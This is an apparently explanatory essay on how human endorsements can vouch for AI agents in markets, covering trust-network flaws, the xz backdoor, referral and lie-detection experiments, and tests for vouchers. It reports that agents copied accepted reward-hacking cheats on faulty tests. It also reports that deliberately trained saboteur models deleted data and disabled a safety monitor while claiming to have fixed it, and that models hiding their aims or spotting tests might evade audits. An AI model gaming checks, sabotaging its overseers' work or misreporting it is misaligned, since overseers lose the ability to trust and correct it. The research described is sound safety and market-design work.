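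Neither system passes on warnings very well. Because EigenTrust treats negative ratings as zero, the clinic gives an agent that cheated it the same rating as a stranger. In the public discussion of *ERC-8107*, a reviewer pointed out a related flaw. An agent that a gatekeeper distrusted could still get in if the gatekeeper trusted somebody who endorsed it. Bryan has since added a "denial", which lets a gatekeeper exclude an agent whatever others think of it. But a denial by anyone else only blocks that person's own direct link to the agent. If the pharmacist discovers a fraud and denies the seller, the path from the gatekeeper through her agent and then the wholesaler's agent to the seller remains valid.

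Trust can also pass to someone who didn't earn it. When an Ethereum name changes hands, the new owner inherits every endorsement of that name and can issue new endorsements from it. If a respected auditor sells auditor.eth, the buyer becomes the anchor for every gate that requires it. Bryan recommends that endorsements for high-stakes uses expire within 90 days and that organisers watch for changes of control. But the name stays on a gate's list of required anchors even after the endorsements expire, so somebody has to notice the sale and change the list.

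### The xz backdoor

Even someone who examines a long record can trust the wrong person. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan's contributions were useful. In 2022, several other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Investigators later suspected that these accounts were part of the same operation. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and was publishing new versions by 2023.

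In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing a hidden backdoor that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands remotely on affected systems. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not most stable ones.

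Collin had seen about two years of Jia Tan's real work, which told him more than a brief message or a photograph could. The work was good evidence of ability. It was poor evidence of integrity, because an attacker who needed Collin's trust had as much reason to do good work as an honest contributor. A work record helps distinguish attackers from honest contributors only if the attackers behave differently before they gain control.

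The error then spread because others relied on Collin's decision. People who maintained Linux systems accepted new versions of xz because they trusted the project, and most users had never heard of Jia Tan. Freund found the backdoor by investigating a measurable fault, without assessing anyone's character.

Jia Tan had to spend years building a good record on one project. An AI agent could do this on hundreds of projects at once, so the effort Collin saw would be weaker evidence of commitment if it came from an agent.

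### When one accepted cheat leads to more

The calculations so far assume an agent is good or bad before anyone endorses it. But agents that work together can learn from what others get away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to return the test's wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. In many of the experiments, agents could also read their teammates' earlier submissions, which software had automatically labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests and "rejected" if they failed.

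Working alone, 7 per cent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from being told how the system accepted work. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents that had seen no cheat still cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

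The label also affected how often agents copied the cheat. When Vaid added one line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic labels and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated, perhaps because they could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test. A reviewer can therefore catch nearly every cheat and still not stop cheating from spreading, if other agents can read the rejected work.

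Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no submission had a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

These results limit what a buyer can learn from a model's cheating rate when it works alone. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17 per cent to 58 per cent when it could see one accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the task.

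The experiments involved only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The cheating also did not always persist. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation with no cheats in view, the share that cheated again was 70 per cent among those who had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those who had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

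The labels came from software, so the experiments do not show how agents respond to a person's approval. But if agents also treat a person's approval as permission, a mistaken endorsement could both admit one bad agent and lead others to copy its behavior. Suppose the clinic's owner approves an invoice without noticing that her purchasing agent split it to avoid a spending limit. Other agents that read the approved invoice might start splitting theirs.

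Warnings worked much better before an approval than after it. When a teammate's cheat had no label and an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning.

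## What makes a human endorsement informative

At the average human rates, one endorsement lowers a 5 per cent risk of fraud to only 4.4 per cent. People who back an agent can refund its victims even if their judgment is poor, but it is less clear whether having something to lose makes their endorsements more reliable. This question matters to lenders that ask customers to recommend new borrowers.

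### Something to lose

Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, ran an experiment with a South African lender whose loans averaged about 3,500 rand ($400). The lender paid existing customers a bonus for referring a friend. A bonus that depends on repayment could work through screening, where customers take more care to recommend a reliable friend, or through enforcement, where they press the friend to repay.

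To separate the two, the lender first promised some customers 100 rand if it approved their friend's loan, and others 100 rand if the friend repaid on time. After approving the loan, it phoned all the customers and changed the terms for half of each group. Half of the first group learned that they would get another 100 rand if the friend repaid. Half of the second group got their money at once, whether or not the friend later repaid. So some customers had chosen a friend with repayment in mind but no longer gained from it, while others began to gain from it only after they had chosen.

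The table shows the share of loans that the lender wrote off as unrecoverable.

| | Customer chose when the bonus depended on approval | Customer chose when the bonus depended on repayment |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus for repayment during the loan | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Bonus for repayment during the loan | 4.7% | 9.2% |

Across both columns, a bonus for repayment during the loan cut write-offs by about 10 percentage points. Write-offs were about 4 points higher among loans chosen with repayment in mind, which could easily be chance. With only 239 loans in the comparison, the experiment can't rule out a benefit from screening of up to about 4 points.

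The customers seem to have tried to choose well. Those whose bonus depended on repayment recommended more colleagues and fellow churchgoers and fewer relatives. The lender also approved 55 per cent of referred applicants, compared with 23 per cent of walk-in applicants. But it based those decisions mainly on credit scores, so the customers may have known only what the scores already showed. A buyer without credit scores might still learn something from a referral.

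The bonus was worth only about 3 per cent of the average loan. Bryan and colleagues think this is too little for the effect to be explained by customers sharing the money with their friends, and they conclude that social pressure caused at least part of it.

The pharmacist could put that kind of pressure on a selling agent's owner, who can correct the agent, send the missing boxes or return the money. She could not put it on the agent itself, which has no friendship with her to protect. A fine would give the owner a similar reason to act, even if the two had never met. But enforcement was easier in South Africa because the borrowers had documented, steady jobs and the loans ran for about ten months on average, so a customer knew where to find the friend and had time to insist on repayment. An owner who takes $900 and closes the account the same afternoon leaves no time for pressure. A voucher's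 stake should therefore help most with owners who mean to stay in business but might neglect their agents.

Bonuses are also poor value where most sellers are honest. Suppose the clinic pays the pharmacist $27, or 3 per cent of the order, whenever a seller she endorsed delivers, and this halves the risk of fraud from 5 to 2.5 per cent. The clinic saves an average of $22.50 per order but pays her about $26. If the risk had started at 20 per cent, roughly the default rate on the South African loans, halving it would save $90 and cost about $24 in bonuses. In a mostly honest market, it may be cheaper to penalise the pharmacist when a seller she endorsed fails to deliver, though she would probably want a fee for taking that risk.

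### What neighbours know

People may be better at choosing where an outsider has few records to consult. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested this in Amravati, India, with 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers. They put near neighbours into groups of about five, asked them to predict whose monthly profits would rise most after a $100 grant, and then gave grants to a random third of the owners. The average grant raised monthly profits by 9.4 per cent of its value, compared with an estimated 24 to 30 per cent for owners whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third.

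These neighbours had much more information than someone judging a one-minute message from a stranger. On average they had visited one another 22 times in the previous month, and over half regularly discussed private family and business matters with someone in their group. Each extra neighbour's opinion, up to the four available, also improved the predictions, with no sign that the later ones helped less. Organisers may also be able to create such knowledge. IGC's *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information to improve targeting* (2026) reports early evidence from Ghana that networking among entrepreneurs produces useful information about them.

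The value of neighbours' opinions over ordinary records is less certain. The researchers' summary, VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019), described neighbours as far better guides than the characteristics of a business. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main results but found a coding error in one table. In the corrected figures, a detailed set of records predicted growth better than the neighbours did, although the two together usually did better than records alone.

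The neighbours were also predicting ability. Someone who knows which tailor would make good use of $100 may not know which one would keep a stranger's $900. Loan repayment is closer to a test of integrity, and the South African customers showed no sign of being able to choose people who would repay.

Neighbours' opinions were less accurate when they had consequences. Hussam and colleagues told half of the groups that the person they ranked highest on questions about income, assets and profits would have a better chance of a grant. When nothing depended on the answers, an owner who was ten percentiles higher in the neighbours' average ranking was actually about 2.4 percentiles higher. With grants at stake, that difference fell by 30 per cent, to about 1.7 percentiles. For individual opinions, it fell by 34 per cent. People gave higher rankings to relatives and close friends.

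Paying for truthful answers largely repaired the damage, although the average improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. To make the payments work even where they couldn't check the truth, the researchers asked each person to rank the others and to guess how everyone else would rank the same people, then calculated payment by comparing answers across the group. They didn't explain the formula, but told participants that honest answers would earn about 100 rupees extra on average, two-thirds of a day's wage. Payment did not improve what people reported about themselves, which suggests that it would be hard to make an owner's praise of his own agent honest this way.

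An AI agent's owner has neighbours in this sense, even though the agent does not. If the owner is a seller, someone who works beside its warehouse can see whether lorries come and go, and earlier buyers know whether their orders arrived. Knowledge of the agent's own behaviour goes out of date faster, because the owner can replace the model overnight.

People can be tempted to shade a report whatever its subject. A pharmacist whose cousin owns the selling agent has the same reason to flatter it as to flatter her cousin's shop. Paying for accuracy could also encourage her to report honestly, as long as the people vouching for the agent do not coordinate their answers. In Amravati, the researchers seated people behind privacy screens to prevent this. On an open platform, a swindler with several accounts could submit matching answers from all of them.

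### Reading what an agent did

Someone vouching for an agent can examine its conduct instead of relying on the impression it makes. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tried this at Anthropic, whose staff use Claude models to write research code and monitor other AI systems. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditing agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who audits Anthropic's models before real releases had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

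He identified all five correctly. He put the probability that a model was working against Anthropic at more than 97 per cent for the saboteurs and less than 50 per cent for each of the harmless models. In one conversation, the sabotage was obvious without any judgment of character. A model that had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing replaced the monitor's lists of warning signs with empty ones, which disabled the detection, and reported that it had fixed the service.

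Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, so the score alone is weak evidence. The conversations he found are more convincing because they show the sabotage directly.

Working alone, the auditing agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged nearly all of the incriminating conversations, but it lost them when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of conversations, partly because the harmless models also misbehaved occasionally. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A program designed to report the worst conversations instead of the average might take over that step. Treutlein and colleagues also say the agent would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less than the harmless models did.

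The test was easy in one important way, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. A model that concealed its aims, or behaved well whenever it recognised a test, might have passed. Also, this kind of audit examines only the model, so it would miss a fraudulent owner who gives a sound model a false stock list.

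Before endorsing a seller, the pharmacist could overpay by $40 as a test and see whether its agent reports the error. She would learn more from this than from a pleasant exchange, unless the agent can tell her test from an ordinary order.

### Advice from a lie detector

Audits take time, so a platform might prefer to give the people who vouch a program that estimates whether a statement is true. Experiments with human lies suggest that people benefit from such programs but would often do better to adopt the programs' estimates as their own.

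von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, collected 1,536 true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained a program to tell them apart. It was right 66.9 per cent of the time, catching 81 per cent of the lies and recognising 53 per cent of the truths, for a d′ of about 0.94. Other people then judged one statement each, knowing that half were lies, and earned 50 pence for a correct answer. Those working alone were right 46.5 per cent of the time. Those who saw the program's verdict were right 56.5 per cent of the time, ten points below the program.

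Most of that shortfall came from participants rejecting the program's accusations. They accepted 87 per cent of its verdicts of "true" but only 40 per cent of its verdicts of "false". Another group had to pay 5 pence to see the verdict, and the roughly one third who paid followed 85 per cent of the accusations. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that having the program available may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto it.

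Reluctance to accuse was a disadvantage here because half the statements were lies. In a market where only 5 per cent of messages are lies, the same program would still wrongly accuse 47 per cent of honest senders. Only about 8 per cent of its accusations would be correct, so an owner could sensibly ignore most of them.

That defence is weaker when the program is very accurate. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge statements about events such as car accidents and operations. Some saw verdicts from a detector that the researchers had simulated, using the right answers, to be 89 per cent accurate. On the AUC, the measure Steyvers and colleagues used for readers' confidence (0.50 is chance), the detector alone scored 0.90 and people with its advice scored 0.76.

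Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1.8 for the detector and 1.0 for the people. Unaided people score about 0.2, so the advice made them far better judges than usual, even though they failed to use much of the information in it.

People's judgments differed most from the detector's when it was confident that a statement was a lie. This might be partly because a verdict near the end of the rating scale leaves more room for disagreement, but the differences did not grow in the same way when the detector was confident that a statement was true. People who believed they were better than the detector also differed more from it. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people could adjust or overrule a program that was 69 per cent accurate, and their changes reduced accuracy to chance.

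Even an ideal way of combining the two would gain little from the person. If their errors are independent, the best possible combination has a d′ equal to the square root of the sum of the two squares:

combined d′ = √(1.81² + 0.20²) ≈ 1.82

A voucher who has read only the message given to the detector should therefore almost always accept its verdict. She has good reason to overrule it when she has information the detector wasn't given, such as the courier's records.

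No detector available for general use is as good as the simulated one. Loconte and colleagues report that existing programs are about 60 to 90 per cent accurate and often do worse on subjects outside their training.

### AI judges of human lies

A general-purpose language model is an obvious substitute because it needs no special training data. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) describes 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were lying. In one study, the AI judges caught 85.8 per cent of the lies but recognised only 19.5 per cent of the truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university account of the work.

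The judges caught six in seven lies, but they also judged four in five true statements to be lies. Their d′, which measures how well they told lies from truths, was about 0.21, almost exactly the human average. They were roughly as skilled as an ordinary person, but they leaned towards disbelief, whereas people usually lean towards belief. In a market where 5 per cent of senders lie, such a judge would wrongly accuse 765 of every 950 honest senders.

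The model's leaning varied. When speakers described their feelings about friends, it tended to believe them and was also most accurate, at 57.7 per cent. Earlier experiments by Markowitz and Hancock had found other models too trusting.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) shows how easily a judge's tendency to call statements honest can change. Language models judged statements using different theories of lying. They called 88.1 per cent of statements honest when using truth-default theory, and 32.2 per cent when using a theory based on looking for details a listener could verify. Accuracy varied much less, from 50.9 to 58.8 per cent across all the theories, and was 54.6 per cent overall. A platform that instructed an AI judge to be stricter could therefore get many more accusations with hardly any improvement in accuracy.

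Gemini 1.5 Flash is far behind the models of late 2026, so its results say little about what the best current models can do.

### Testing vouchers on known cases

A platform can measure a voucher's skill by showing her agents that it already knows to be good or bad, in equal numbers, and counting her correct answers. The number of cases it needs depends on how skilled she is. Suppose someone who guesses should have a 5 per cent chance of passing, and someone with a true accuracy of p should have an 80 per cent chance. The usual approximation is:

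n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Here 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent limit on lucky passes and 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of recognising real skill.

| True accuracy | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 54% | about 960 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 65% | about 67 |
| 75% | about 23 |

A pharmacist who assessed one seller a month would need 80 years to show that she had the average person's accuracy of 54 per cent. If her accuracy were 75 per cent, she could show it in under two years, or in an afternoon with prepared cases. That higher accuracy would also make her endorsement more useful. If she recognised 75 per cent of good sellers and 75 per cent of bad ones, her endorsement would reduce a 5 per cent risk to about 1.7 per cent, and the clinic's average loss on a $900 order from $45 to about $16.

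On the shorter test she would pass with 16 correct answers out of 23. But a platform that tested many people would have to allow for luck. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 20 of them with 75 per cent accuracy and the rest guessing. About 16 of the skilled applicants would pass, but so would about 46 of the guessers. Testing those who passed on 23 new cases would leave about 13 skilled people and 2 guessers.

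Finding suitable test cases is harder than doing the arithmetic. Past orders are one source, but they would leave out the sellers whom everyone rejected, because a platform learns how an order turned out only if somebody placed it. The platform could also build bad agents on purpose, as Anthropic did with its saboteurs. A voucher who catches agents that make no effort to hide may still miss those that do, so the test cases would have to become more deceptive as real frauds did.

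The mix of cases in a test also poses a problem. If 5 per cent of sellers are bad, a realistic set of 23 would contain only one or two bad ones, too few to estimate a hit rate. Making half of them bad solves that but puts the voucher on her guard, and she may be less suspicious at work. A short test also wouldn't show whether she stops paying attention after her fiftieth case, as users of coding agents seem to do. A platform could address both problems by mixing a few known cases into her ordinary work, without telling her which they are, and combining the results over several months.

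Passing such a test would show that a voucher can recognise a bad agent, but she might still endorse one that belongs to her cousin, as the neighbours in Amravati favoured their relatives. So a platform would have reason to keep paying for accuracy after a voucher qualifies, and to check her endorsements of friends' and relatives' agents against what those agents later deliver.
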